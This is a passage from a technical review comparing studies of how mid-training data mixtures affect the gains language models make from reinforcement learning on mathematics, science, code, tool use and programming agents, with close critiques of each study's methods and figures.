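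Zhang and colleagues emphasise that combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Mid-training looks less favourable when measured by pass@128. The 80% option had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems at 4.2 billion tokens, but reinforcement learning alone did best from 8.4 billion tokens upwards. In this setting, mid-training saved computation, but a model could reach the hardest problems without it. That may be because the base model could already solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations and so had rewards to learn from.

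The formula also counts every rollout as the full 2,048 tokens. Many are probably shorter, so it may overstate the compute used for reinforcement learning. But it counts only arithmetic, and generating text one token at a time usually takes longer than the arithmetic alone would suggest.

### Reinforcement learning on unfinished models

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on text much closer to what developers use: 50 billion tokens of web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, code and mathematics. They saved copies of the model during pretraining, then trained each copy with GRPO until its scores stopped improving.

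After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The low starting score probably wasn't due to a poor prompt, because the team tested the models before reinforcement learning with eight solved examples in the prompt, the number that worked best for them, and afterwards with none. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as fine-tuning on one solution per question and then applying reinforcement learning.

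However, the 18% is a best case. For copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds failed to improve, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. They don't say how often seeds failed. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, the reward on held-out questions levelled off at 10%, which the model could earn for correct formatting alone. Pass@1 on GSM8K barely rose, and pass@32 fell. We might expect such failures when a model starts with so few correct answers, because chance then decides whether it finds enough of them to learn from.

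The model had already seen a lot of mathematics by the time of this early success. About 20% of the pretraining text was mathematical, so the model had seen roughly 800 million tokens of it by the 4-billion mark if the text was evenly mixed. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that 20% is a much larger share than in typical web text. Because the mixture is closer to mid-training data than to ordinary pretraining data, we can't infer from this experiment when reinforcement learning would start to work on a general model.

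### More mathematics or a larger model

Reinforcement learning alone was less effective on the harder MATH problems, where it stayed behind fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies: a model four times as large trained on the same text, and a model of the original size with another 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text mixed in throughout pretraining. Training compute, estimated at 6 operations per parameter per token, compares as follows.

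| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Relative compute | RL gain on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 1.0 | baseline |
| 4 billion | 50 billion | 4.0 | no larger |
| 1 billion | 60 billion | 1.2 | much larger |

The larger model scored higher than the original both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no greater. Training on extra text increased the gain and brought reinforcement learning alone level with fine-tuning. This strongly supports the claim about gains, and the model trained on more text used less than a third of the larger model's computation.

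The comparison lacks a model trained on 10 billion extra tokens of general text, so some of the benefit could come from longer training. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the added text was aimed closely at the test. It came from the data for Olmo 3 and included about 1.1 billion tokens of solutions to problems in the style of MATH. Another 1.7 billion came from a reproduction of MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, the collection that OctoThinker used. Most of the rest was a reproduction of another mathematical collection. (The listed sources add up to about 8.5 billion tokens, not 10 billion, and the paper does not account for the difference.)

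Sampling more answers per question did not make up for a lack of better data. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on questions that it answered correctly at most 8 times in 64. It reached a similar accuracy whether it sampled 5 answers per question or 64. Sampling more answers helped it learn more from each question, but sampling 5 took less computation to reach the same accuracy. The number of samples could matter more on questions that a model almost never solves.

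### Direct training and training after imitation

Bansal and colleagues also offer an explanation for the dispute over sharpening. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a saved copy, both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K rose. When they first fine-tuned the copy on solutions, pass@32 rose a good deal, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions, leaving little new to find during reinforcement learning.

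*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found a similar contrast with up to 512 attempts. When a model had learned the component skills of a task separately, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the starting model grew with the number of attempts. When fine-tuning had already taught the complete task, the starting model caught up by 32 attempts.

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, whether training counts as sharpening or expansion depends partly on the starting point used for comparison. Both routes led to about the same pass@32 on GSM8K. The last stage of the longer route was sharpening relative to the fine-tuned model, but the whole route was expansion relative to the copy saved during pretraining. Two studies could therefore describe the same final model in opposite ways.

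The expansion on GSM8K might shrink or disappear at 256 attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, but many of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested needed more attempts than that to overtake their trained versions. Measuring the saved copies with more attempts would show whether the expansion holds, without any new training.

Sharpening can also appear without prior fine-tuning. The Qwen and Llama models in the mathematics tests by Yue and colleagues showed it even though they went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining included questions with solutions, which may have had an effect similar to fine-tuning. If so, sharpening in Qwen could still depend on fine-tuning of a kind, but only the company could confirm what the pretraining data contained.

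### How much of the dispute remains

According to Zhang and colleagues, the two sides tested tasks of different difficulty. Models have little room to improve their pass@k on familiar mathematics, but a lot on synthetic tasks. This fits some of the data, such as Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH500 before any reinforcement learning.

It fits the Omni-MATH results less well. The base model failed on 31% of the new problems in 256 attempts, so it had plenty of room to improve. Many of the training problems were at the edge of its competence, since it solved only 9.9% of them with one attempt but 67.2% with 256. Both conditions for expansion seem to hold, yet pass@256 fell.

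One possible reason is that the unsolved olympiad problems need a theorem or trick that the model has never learned, and practice on other problems won't supply it. A longer arithmetic story only needs more of the same steps. Neither study tested this explanation. A useful experiment would add text to mid-training that teaches the theorems or tricks the unsolved problems need, without giving the solutions, and then repeat the reinforcement learning.

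Researchers also disagree about how much of a skill the earlier text must contain. Yuan and colleagues found that separate skills were enough, because reinforcement learning taught the model to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result on problems that chain several small algebra exercises together. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five exercises when fine-tuning had included chains of two, but it brought no improvement when fine-tuning had covered only single exercises, even though the model could do each exercise separately.

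The school-story results don't show which of these views is right. Zhang and colleagues describe two-operation problems as basic building blocks, but even these combine two operations, and the model had already seen up to 20 combined in the zoo stories. To test whether a model can learn to combine steps from reward alone, they would have had to remove longer chains from the zoo stories too.

### From one per cent to real training text

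The experiment gives little support for using 1% as a target for a real mid-training mixture. The models were small. Zhang and colleagues also tried nothing between 0.1% and 1%, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that tenfold range, and it moved when they changed the difficulty of the school stories or the questions used in reinforcement learning.

The same percentage can also mean very different amounts of text. In their corpus, 1% is 100 million tokens. If a short school story takes about 200 tokens (an invented figure), that is half a million examples of one kind of problem. Qwen's developers report using up to 36 trillion tokens. In a corpus that size, 1% would be 360 billion tokens, and 100 million tokens would be about 0.0003%. We don't know whether the share or the number of examples matters more for a larger model. When the examples appear probably matters too. Gandhi and colleagues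 used only 8.3 million tokens to change how Llama responded to reinforcement learning on Countdown, but they supplied them all at once, just before the reinforcement learning.

The other 99% of the synthetic corpus consisted of the same kind of arithmetic about different things, so the model had to learn little more than new words from the remaining 1%. If a developer adds a small amount of organic chemistry to a mixture of web pages, hardly any of the other text will teach the same reasoning. A rare skill in real text might therefore need far more exposure than 1%. It might also need less, because a model with billions of parameters may learn more from each example, and its training data often contains related ideas in many forms.

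The threshold should also depend on the reinforcement learning budget, since more rollouts or easier questions would give a model with little exposure more correct answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of rollouts, so their threshold applies to one budget.

A developer can measure pass@k on the questions planned for reinforcement learning instead of guessing what percentage of the training text a skill needs. Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. This is partly because models that start out better tend to stay better. But pass@k can at least show whether the model produces any correct answers to reinforce, which a topic's share of the training text cannot show by itself.

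## Other model families, science, code and tool use

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics or arithmetic puzzles, and from Llama, Qwen and small models trained from scratch. Developers also want models that write programs, answer scientific questions and operate other software. Runwal and colleagues, at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, ran the broadest test of whether mid-training's effect extends to other models and subjects. They gave seven base models the same mid-training, then trained them with reinforcement learning.

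### One recipe for seven base models

The models have 3 to 24 billion parameters and come from the IBM Granite, Llama, Mistral and NVIDIA Nemotron-H families. Two are hybrids that combine the usual attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

Mid-training took 25,000 steps and about 27 billion tokens per model. The team kept OctoThinker's small share of instruction data but added general web text and two further subjects. The simplest mixture covered mathematics, the next added code, and the full mixture added science. The team used worked solutions for all three subjects, and web documents only for mathematics and code.

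The table gives percentage scores before and after mid-training on the full mixture, without reinforcement learning. The mathematics score averages AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The code score averages two sets of programming problems, and the science score is for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Base model | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4 Micro (3B) | 26.3 → 43.0 | 1.3 → 8.6 | 21.6 → 34.3 |
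| Granite-4-H Micro (3B, hybrid) | 13.3 → 46.6 | 0.7 → 11.8 | 20.9 → 32.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 → 41.3 | 0.1 → 9.8 | 26.9 → 24.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 20.2 → 21.0 |
| Granite-3.3 (8B) | 9.0 → 48.8 | 2.1 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 |
| Nemotron-H (8B, hybrid) | 18.0 → 39.5 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 4.2 → 32.0 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 9.5 → 47.0 | 0.2 → 10.1 | 22.6 → 22.1 |

Mathematics and code scores improved in every model. The science scores are harder to interpret, because each question has four options and guessing gives about 25%. Llama and the two Mistral models were still at or below that level after mid-training. Nemotron-H started at 4.2%, which is so far below guessing that it must have failed to give a usable answer to most questions. Much of its improvement therefore probably came from learning to finish its answers properly.

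The team compared all three mixtures on Granite-3.3. Adding code to mathematics raised the code score from 2.8% to 10.7%, and adding science raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 19.0% to 29.1%. The mathematics score also rose with each addition, from 36.4% to 45.0% and then 48.8%, although these are single runs.

### What each stage added

Runwal and colleagues followed three of the models through both stages in more detail. Mid-training added more points than reinforcement learning on average across the three subjects, but the two stages improved different subjects. The next table shows the change in points for the best version of each model.

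| Model | Stage | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mid-training | +5.7 | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| | Reinforcement learning | +7.4 | +3.4 | +15.0 |
| Granite-3.3 | Mid-training | +8.5 | +39.8 | +6.6 |
| | Reinforcement learning | +9.8 | +3.3 | +23.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Mid-training | +9.7 | +40.7 | −2.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | +5.8 | +6.8 | +17.7 |

Around 90% of the improvement in mathematics came from mid-training, while most or all of the improvement in science came during reinforcement learning. Including more science tests in the average would therefore have made reinforcement learning look more important. The team also reports the best checkpoint from each reinforcement learning run, which probably inflates the gains from that stage a little.

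Granite-3.3 improved at code even without reinforcement learning. Mid-training had made it much worse at finding information in very long documents, because the training texts were at most 8,192 tokens long. The team repaired most of this damage with 1,000 steps of next-token training on longer texts, including programming solutions with long reasoning. This training also raised the code score of the version mid-trained on mathematics and code from 10.7% to 25.5%, whereas reinforcement learning raised the same version's score to only about 20%.

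Runwal and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems Granite could solve, because the model began to solve programming questions that it had failed in all 16 earlier attempts. This is weak evidence, since 16 failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 17%, and the model was practising on these same questions.

### Reinforcement learning without mid-training

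The team ran the same reinforcement learning directly on four of the base models. Granite-3.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B improved somewhat on MATH500 and code, but their AIME scores stayed near zero. Granite ended up scoring about 37 points lower than its mid-trained version in mathematics and 14 points lower in code. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama and Mistral scored lower after reinforcement learning than before it.

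Nemotron-H was the exception and made moderate progress on AIME. Runwal and colleagues suggest that its pretraining included better mathematical data. Nemotron-H already scored 49.5% on MATH500, compared with 26.1% for Granite, 6.5% for Llama and 1.7% for Mistral, so it would have produced more correct answers to learn from.

The comparison is unfair to the base models, though, because the team chose the questions using the mid-trained Granite. For mathematics, it kept only questions that this model answered correctly exactly once in 16 attempts. A model with a success rate of 1 in 16 gets at least one correct answer in about 64% of groups of 16. For a base model with a success rate of 1 in 160, the share would be about 10%. The rewards also favoured answers that put the thinking inside special tags, a format the mid-trained models could have learned from their data.

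Easier questions would probably have helped the base models, but perhaps not on AIME. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, questions chosen to suit Llama-3.1-8B raised its average score but not its AIME score. Runwal and colleagues used the same questions for every model to keep the comparison consistent, and they acknowledge that questions chosen for each model would likely work better.

### Changing one mixture at a time

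A better-controlled experiment varied the data in both stages. The team mid-trained Llama, Granite and Mistral-7B with and without science data, then ran reinforcement learning on each version with and without science questions. Every mixture included mathematics and code. Changing the mid-training mixture moved the final average score by about 3 to 6 points, while changing the reinforcement learning mixture moved it by less than 2.

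The difference was largest on GPQA-Diamond, shown here in percent.

| Model | Science in mid-training | Before RL | After RL without science | After RL with science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 19.5 | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| | yes | 21.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Granite-3.3 | no | 19.0 | 35.5 | 35.7 |
| | yes | 29.1 | 52.9 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B | no | 16.0 | 29.1 | 28.3 |
| | yes | 24.1 | 40.9 | 41.8 |

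Most models mid-trained with science data gained 17 to 28 points during reinforcement learning, but the scores of models that had no science data also rose. Runwal and colleagues therefore overstate the effect of science data when they say it "unlocks" these gains.

After the same reinforcement learning (RL), models mid-trained on science scored 11 to 17 points higher than those mid-trained without it. They were already 1.5 to 10 points ahead before RL, so the science data increased the gain from RL by roughly 4 to 10 points. This supports the claim that mid-training data can increase RL gains in a subject other than mathematics. Llama is the clearest case because its scores with and without science mid-training were almost equal before RL. Without science in mid-training, it scored at about the level of guessing after RL, even when RL included science questions.

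The worked science solutions may have helped mainly by teaching the models to reason at length and then choose one of the options, rather than by teaching them science. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code raised the science scores about as much as reinforcement learning that included science. Mid-training on mathematics alone lowered Granite's GPQA-Diamond score from 22.6% to 17.3%, which suggests that the model gave usable answers to multiple-choice questions less often.

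After reinforcement learning without mid-training, Granite finished only about 5 points behind its fully mid-trained version in science. That implies a score of about 46%, roughly 10 points above the version mid-trained on mathematics and code. So for Granite, the science data may have mostly prevented harm from the rest of the mid-training. This does not explain the results for Llama and Mistral, whose science scores fell under reinforcement learning alone.

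The small effect of changing the reinforcement learning mixture applies only to adding or removing science questions. The choice of questions can still matter in other ways, as their difficulty clearly did in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

### Why the number of changed weights says little about behaviour

Runwal and colleagues also compared the models' weights before and after each stage, counting a weight as changed if it moved by more than 1% of its value. Mid-training changed over 90% of the weights in Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, while reinforcement learning changed about 5%. The total distance the weights moved was 370 to 580 times larger in mid-training than in reinforcement learning.

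Much of the difference between the 90% for mid-training and the 5% for reinforcement learning comes from the training settings, so these figures don't measure how much each stage determines a model's behaviour. The learning rate was 100 times higher in mid-training, which also ran for 25 times as many steps. The optimiser typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so mid-training could move each weight up to about 2,500 times as far.

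Changing a small share of a model's weights can also have a large effect. Mid-training changed 97% of Nemotron-H's weights, and its accuracy on 200 MATH500 problems fell from 66.6% to 61.6%. Reinforcement learning then changed about 6% of the weights and raised accuracy to 83.0%.

How much a model's weights change does not show what it has learned. The weights of the two Granite versions mid-trained with and without science data had moved almost exactly the same distance from the base model, but in quite different directions, and the versions' science scores differed by 10 points. Reinforcement learning also changed about as many weights in the base models as in the mid-trained ones, but with very different results. The team takes this as a sign that mid-training puts a model where small changes can help, but says that the causal mechanism "remains to be established".

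The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of the same texts before and after reinforcement learning. The similarity was above 0.998 in every layer, where 1 means an identical arrangement. But they used fixed texts and averaged over all the tokens, so the comparison could miss a slight shift in the choice of one word that changes the rest of a long solution.

Tests of the answers themselves are more informative. On the same MATH500 problems, mid-training raised Granite's median answer length from 120 tokens to 2,254, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 1,700. Llama's median rose from 158 to 1,052 after mid-training and to 1,188 after reinforcement learning. Mid-training caused most of the change in length in both models. Llama's accuracy rose from 2.6% to 43.1% after mid-training and to 64.6% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore produced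 about a third of the total gain in accuracy, although it changed only a small share of the weights.

### Borrowed solutions in the mixture

The worked solutions in this mixture raise the same problem as those in OctoThinker. Many are distilled traces, including DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics, code and science questions. Runwal and colleagues did not test a mixture without such traces, so they can't separate the benefit of training on text about a subject from the benefit of imitating a reasoning model.

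One of their examples shows how much the style changed. The problem asks for the number of cars at a dealership, given some percentages, and the answer is 600. The base Granite model wrote a short Python program that would have printed 600, but it couldn't run the program and answered 360, though the researchers think it went wrong by rushing to an answer without reasoning. After mid-training, Granite opened with "Okay, let's see", worked through the percentages in words, checked the result and answered correctly. Reinforcement learning left this style almost unchanged.

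Leaked test questions are a less serious concern, at least for the gains during reinforcement learning. The team tested two of the models on AIME 2026, which appeared after all the training had finished, so the models couldn't have memorised its answers. Both made modest gains during reinforcement learning, with Granite-3.3 rising from about 33% to 37% and Mistral-Small from about 30% to 38%.

The study also has no model mid-trained only on general text for the same number of tokens. The comparison between mid-training with and without science data partly makes up for this, because both versions had the same token budget.

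### Learning to use tools

A model that uses tools has to choose a program, supply the right inputs and react to what comes back. *MidTool*, from the University of Washington and the software company Snowflake, tested whether mid-training helps with this. Its dataset contains 20.3 billion tokens of technical web pages, manuals, code and records of tool use. Larger models generated much of this text, writing questions, answers and sequences of tool calls based on collected documents.

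The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B base models on this mixture, then fine-tuned them on 100,000 examples of tool use. They gave other copies only the fine-tuning. All the models then went through 64 steps of GRPO in simulated environments. The copies not trained on the mixture nearly caught up in training reward, as described earlier, but results on other tests were quite different.

BFCL tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. The table shows overall scores before and after reinforcement learning, with the gain in brackets.

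| Test | Model | Without mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 4B | 39.7 → 39.5 (−0.2) | 50.3 → 54.2 (+3.9) |
| BFCL | 8B | 47.6 → 45.8 (−1.8) | 51.1 → 55.1 (+4.0) |
| τ²-Bench | 4B | 8.5 → 13.0 (+4.5) | 12.2 → 20.0 (+7.7) |
| τ²-Bench | 8B | 10.4 → 17.6 (+7.2) | 14.8 → 21.3 (+6.6) |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 13.2 → 14.5 (+1.3) | 18.7 → 23.8 (+5.1) |
| MCP-Universe | 8B | 15.2 → 15.7 (+0.5) | 17.8 → 25.2 (+7.3) |

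The mid-trained models scored higher before reinforcement learning in every row and gained more from it in five of the six. The unmodified models seem to have learned to succeed in the training environments but not much that transferred to other tools. These results are evidence from outside mathematics that mid-training increases what a model gains from reinforcement learning. They also show why training reward alone is a poor way to compare two models.

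On MCP-Universe, the mid-trained 4B model completed about nine more tasks after reinforcement learning, and all of that net increase came from financial analysis. None of the models completed a single web-search task. The researchers think web search needs its own training data because it involves gathering evidence over many steps and revising the search along the way. They don't report repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

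A control with the 4B model shows that more training alone was not enough. The team trained another copy on 20 billion tokens of Olmo 3's general mid-training mixture, then applied the same fine-tuning. This copy scored 43.1% on BFCL, compared with 50.3% for the model trained on tool use and 39.7% for the one with no mid-training. On MCP-Universe it scored 5.4, the lowest in the comparison.

Most of the benefit came from the synthetic examples. When the team removed them and kept only the original web pages, manuals and code, the BFCL score was 42.3%, about the same as with the general mixture, and the other two overall scores were slightly below those of the model with no mid-training. A stronger model's demonstrations therefore matter here as well. The team made these comparisons before reinforcement learning, so they explain the higher starting scores better than the larger gains that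 followed.

### Programming agents

Singhal and colleagues studied agents that fix problems in large codebases. In the 20-step reinforcement learning run described earlier, their mid-trained 30-billion-parameter model kept its two-point lead over the comparison model on SWE-bench Verified, but neither model improved.

The mid-trained model also did better on some other measurements from the same run. It earned 4.3% more reward, gave answers that were 12% shorter, and broke the required format about a tenth as often. Its pass@8 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 44.9% to 46.1%, while the other model's fell from 46.1% to 39.3%. That fall is only six tasks out of 89, and each model had a single run.

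In a longer mid-training run by Singhal and colleagues, with 500 billion tokens, pass@3 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72.2% to 75.0%, measured after fine-tuning. By the sampling argument, this makes a larger gain from reinforcement learning plausible. They limited agent records to 10–15% of their mixtures because, in their experience, too much training on such material beforehand can reduce the gain from reinforcement learning. They did not test that limit with reinforcement learning in this study.

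### Evidence from larger models

Singhal and colleagues also mid-trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens, then compared it with the unmodified version after giving both the same fine-tuning. The mid-trained model scored 15.7% on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, compared with 11.7% for the unmodified version. It also scored higher on SWE-bench Verified (74.3% compared with 72.9%), but one to two points lower on two related tests. They found reinforcement learning too expensive at this size, so the experiment does not directly measure RL gains.

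Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The company continued pretraining it on mostly code, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

To study how these stages interact, Cursor used a smaller Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion active. It made three versions with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same short fine-tuning, followed by the same reinforcement learning. Versions that better predicted Cursor's own code after fine-tuning earned higher rewards after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps.

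This extends the evidence to realistic programming work, but the comparison has only three points and reports only the final reward. A better-trained version may have started with a higher reward and gained no more from reinforcement learning than the others. The result also partly conflicts with that of Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA, who used a similar measure of how well a base model predicts code and found that it did not track results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide their choices. One possible reason is that Cursor changed only the amount of training on one mixture, while the NVIDIA team was also choosing between different mixtures and settings. The measure may be useful for tracking progress on a single mixture but unreliable for choosing between mixtures or settings.

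Cursor reports that reinforcement learning improved the trillion-parameter model's average score and its score for the best of several attempts. The company takes this as a sign that the model found correct solutions to more problems. However, its account of continued pretraining describes no matching run that started from the original Kimi K2.5, so it's unclear how much the extra code data contributed to the improvement.

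None of these studies takes a model of more than 30 billion parameters and compares the same reinforcement learning with and without mid-training. Companies may have run such comparisons without publishing them. According to Singhal and colleagues, technical reports on leading coding models describe mid-training in general terms but rarely measure the effect of each choice. A larger model might need less mid-training because it has already learned more from general text, or it might learn more from the same mixture. The published results for smaller models don't settle which is more likely.

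## Whether later training can make up for missing data

Liu and colleagues concluded that mathematical pretraining raises the "ceiling" of reinforcement learning. If they are right, later training should not be able to make up for missing data. A developer could try fine-tuning the model more, running reinforcement learning for longer, using rewards during mid-training, or mixing worked solutions into reinforcement learning.

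### Doubling the fine-tuning

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. One version was trained only on general web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with reasoned answers made up 20% of the text. These came from a large, varied collection of short answers (averaging about 550 tokens), a small collection of long solutions by strong models (averaging over 10,000 tokens), or both.

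The researchers then fine-tuned all four versions on the long solutions. They also gave the version without reasoning data twice as much fine-tuning, to see whether it could catch up. The overall score below is a percentage that weights mathematics, science, code and instruction following equally.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Fine-tuning | Mathematics | Science | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
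| None | standard | 42.8 | 35.8 | 10.5 | 29.9 |
| None | doubled | 48.1 | 40.7 | 14.6 | 34.0 |
| Long solutions | standard | 50.5 | 40.0 | 24.8 | 37.3 |
| Short answers | standard | 60.8 | 50.7 | 28.6 | 46.7 |
| Both | standard | 64.7 | 53.7 | 35.6 | 51.0 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't replace reasoning data in pretraining. But doubling the fine-tuning closed more than half of the gap to the model pretrained on long solutions, and in science the model with doubled fine-tuning scored slightly higher. About three-quarters of the remaining gap comes from code, which they measured with a single benchmark. The gap to the model pretrained on both collections was still 17 points. They report that doubling added 7.4 points, not the 4.1 in this table, apparently because they compare it with an average over several fine-tuning sets.

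The versions also saw very different amounts of reasoning data. Those given it before fine-tuning saw 200 billion tokens of it at that stage, which is 20% of 1 trillion. The standard fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, or about 48 billion tokens if they averaged 10,000 each, bringing the total for those versions to about 248 billion. With doubled fine-tuning, the version without earlier reasoning data would see about 96 billion. It would have needed about five times the standard fine-tuning to match the others.

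The choice of fine-tuning data could also matter more than the pretraining data. The three versions pretrained with reasoning data averaged only 32.3% in mathematics after fine-tuning on short answers, while the version pretrained without it scored 42.8% after fine-tuning on long solutions.

Finally, they ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the version with no reasoning data and the version with both collections. They report that the gap between the two kept growing, but on the eight benchmarks they used both before and after reinforcement learning, it shrank from 20.8 to 18.7 points. Reinforcement learning raised the weaker version's score by 1.8 points and lowered the stronger version's by 0.3. This supports the claim that earlier data determines the starting score, but not the claim that it increases the gain from reinforcement learning.

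### Longer reinforcement learning

Training for longer did not help in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, where the model never earned a reward. With larger training budgets, however, Zhang and colleagues got their best pass@128 on the hardest problems from reinforcement learning alone.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) compared starting points for AI agents on simulated shopping, household tasks in a text world, and questions that require search. Some copies of the models had only imitated expert actions. Others had also learned from the results of their own actions, without rewards, by predicting what would happen next or by reflecting on their choices. After all of them went through the same reinforcement learning, the copies with this extra experience were still ahead in every case. Their lead had grown in some cases, including the household tasks, and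 narrowed in others.

This is evidence that a gap can last through an ordinary run, but not that it is permanent. If the gap is still narrowing when training stops, a longer run might close it. A test of longer training should start from a model that has not learned from distilled traces. Otherwise, solutions that appear late in the run could be ones the model had already learned to imitate.

### Rewards during mid-training

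*Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, from Meta, moves some of the reinforcement learning into mid-training. The method has three steps:

1. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, inserts short "thoughts" into web pages and mathematical text.
2. The smaller model trains on half of this text by predicting the next token.
3. On the other half, the smaller model reads the start of a passage, writes its own thoughts and predicts how the passage continues. The larger model compares this prediction with the real continuation and gives a reward of 1 for a good match and 0 otherwise.

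This kind of reward doesn't require questions with stored answers, so the method can use ordinary documents. The researchers then trained each version of Llama-3-8B with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 mathematics questions. The scores below are percentages averaged over four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond.

| Mid-training | Before later RL | After later RL | RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|
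| None | 4.8 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Original text | 10.0 | 16.5 | 6.5 |
| Text with thoughts | 22.2 | 34.8 | 12.6 |
| Text with thoughts, then rewards | 33.9 | 38.4 | 4.5 |

Later reinforcement learning made up for most of the effect of skipping the reward phase. The version with that phase began with an 11.7-point lead over the one trained only on text with thoughts, and the lead shrank to 3.6 points. But later reinforcement learning did not make up for missing thoughts. The lead of the version trained on text with thoughts over the one trained on the original text grew from about 12 points to about 18, although both had used 10.5 billion tokens.

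In this experiment, an early round of rewards was much easier to replace than text that shows reasoning. But that text came from a far larger model, so its benefit may come mostly from distillation. The study also doesn't test whether using the early reward phase's computation for more reinforcement learning later would have closed the remaining 3.6-point gap.

The version with no mid-training may also have done badly because the training questions were too hard for it. It reached 21.7% on GSM8K, compared with 79.3% for the version with the full mid-training. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Llama-3.1-8B had no added mid-training but reached 79.2% after reinforcement learning on easier questions. The comparison is rough because the Llama releases may differ and the easier questions included GSM8K's training set. Still, it suggests that, on easy problems, better-chosen training questions can make up for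 a lot of missing data, though they did not raise that Llama's AIME score.

### Why the same text helped Llama and harmed Qwen

The researchers also tried the method on Qwen3-8B, which started with much higher scores. Training on the original text lowered its GSM8K score from 90.7% to 82.2%, and training on text with thoughts lowered it to 63.9%. After 1,000 steps of the reward phase, the score had risen to 89.1%.

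The averages cited earlier, 35.7% for the original model and 36.6% after the reward phase, don't match the five test scores listed with them, which average 59.0% and 59.5%. The whole improvement came from GPQA-Diamond, which rose by 3.7 points, while the average of the four mathematics tests fell slightly. For mathematics, the reward phase therefore did little more than undo the harm from the supervised phase. The study reports no later reinforcement learning on Qwen, so it can't show whether the mid-training would have affected the gain from it.

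The researchers call the drop surprising and don't explain it, though they say they chose Llama-3-8B for the main experiments because it had not gone through mid-training. A likely explanation is that next-token training pulls a model towards the new text even when the model's existing answers are better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers in the style of the new text are right 50% of the time, and that training moves half of a model's answers to that style. Training would then raise a model's accuracy from 10% to 30%, but lower a stronger model's from 75% to 62.5%.

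Qwen3 had already trained on trillions of tokens, including extra reasoning and synthetic text, so it probably had less to gain from another 10.5 billion and more to lose. Its quick recovery also suggests that the supervised phase had mostly hidden its ability rather than erased it. The learning rate could have contributed too, because a high rate can disturb a model that has already been annealed. Training Qwen with the same settings on solutions it had written itself could separate these causes.

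### Mixing worked solutions into reinforcement learning

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the boundary between the stages in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They use a form of reinforcement learning called MaxRL, which trains only on the model's correct answers. If a fraction p of the answers to a question is correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 1/p. For example, if 2 of 16 answers are correct, each of the 2 has a weight of 8, and if 8 are correct, each has a weight of 2. The total is 16 in both cases, so a question that the model rarely solves counts as much as one it often solves.

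This kind of update trains the model to predict the next token in its own correct answers. Web text and worked solutions can therefore be trained on in the same batch with the same loss, which the researchers call unified training.

For their most controlled test, they pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. They also prepared about 800,000 worked solutions to 200,000 logic puzzles about who lives on which floor of a tower. A solver program wrote the solutions, so the model had no stronger language model to imitate.

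The solutions show how to find a named person's best friend and how to find the person on the highest floor, but never how to combine the two to find the best friend of the person on the highest floor. Puzzles with such combined clues first appear in reinforcement learning.

Song and colleagues compared two schedules:

- In staged training, the model finishes pretraining, goes through the solutions one, two or four times, and then starts reinforcement learning with no more solutions.
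- In unified training, the model sees the solutions mixed with web text in the last fifth of pretraining, and then 4 to 64 more solutions alongside the 512 rollouts in each update of reinforcement learning.

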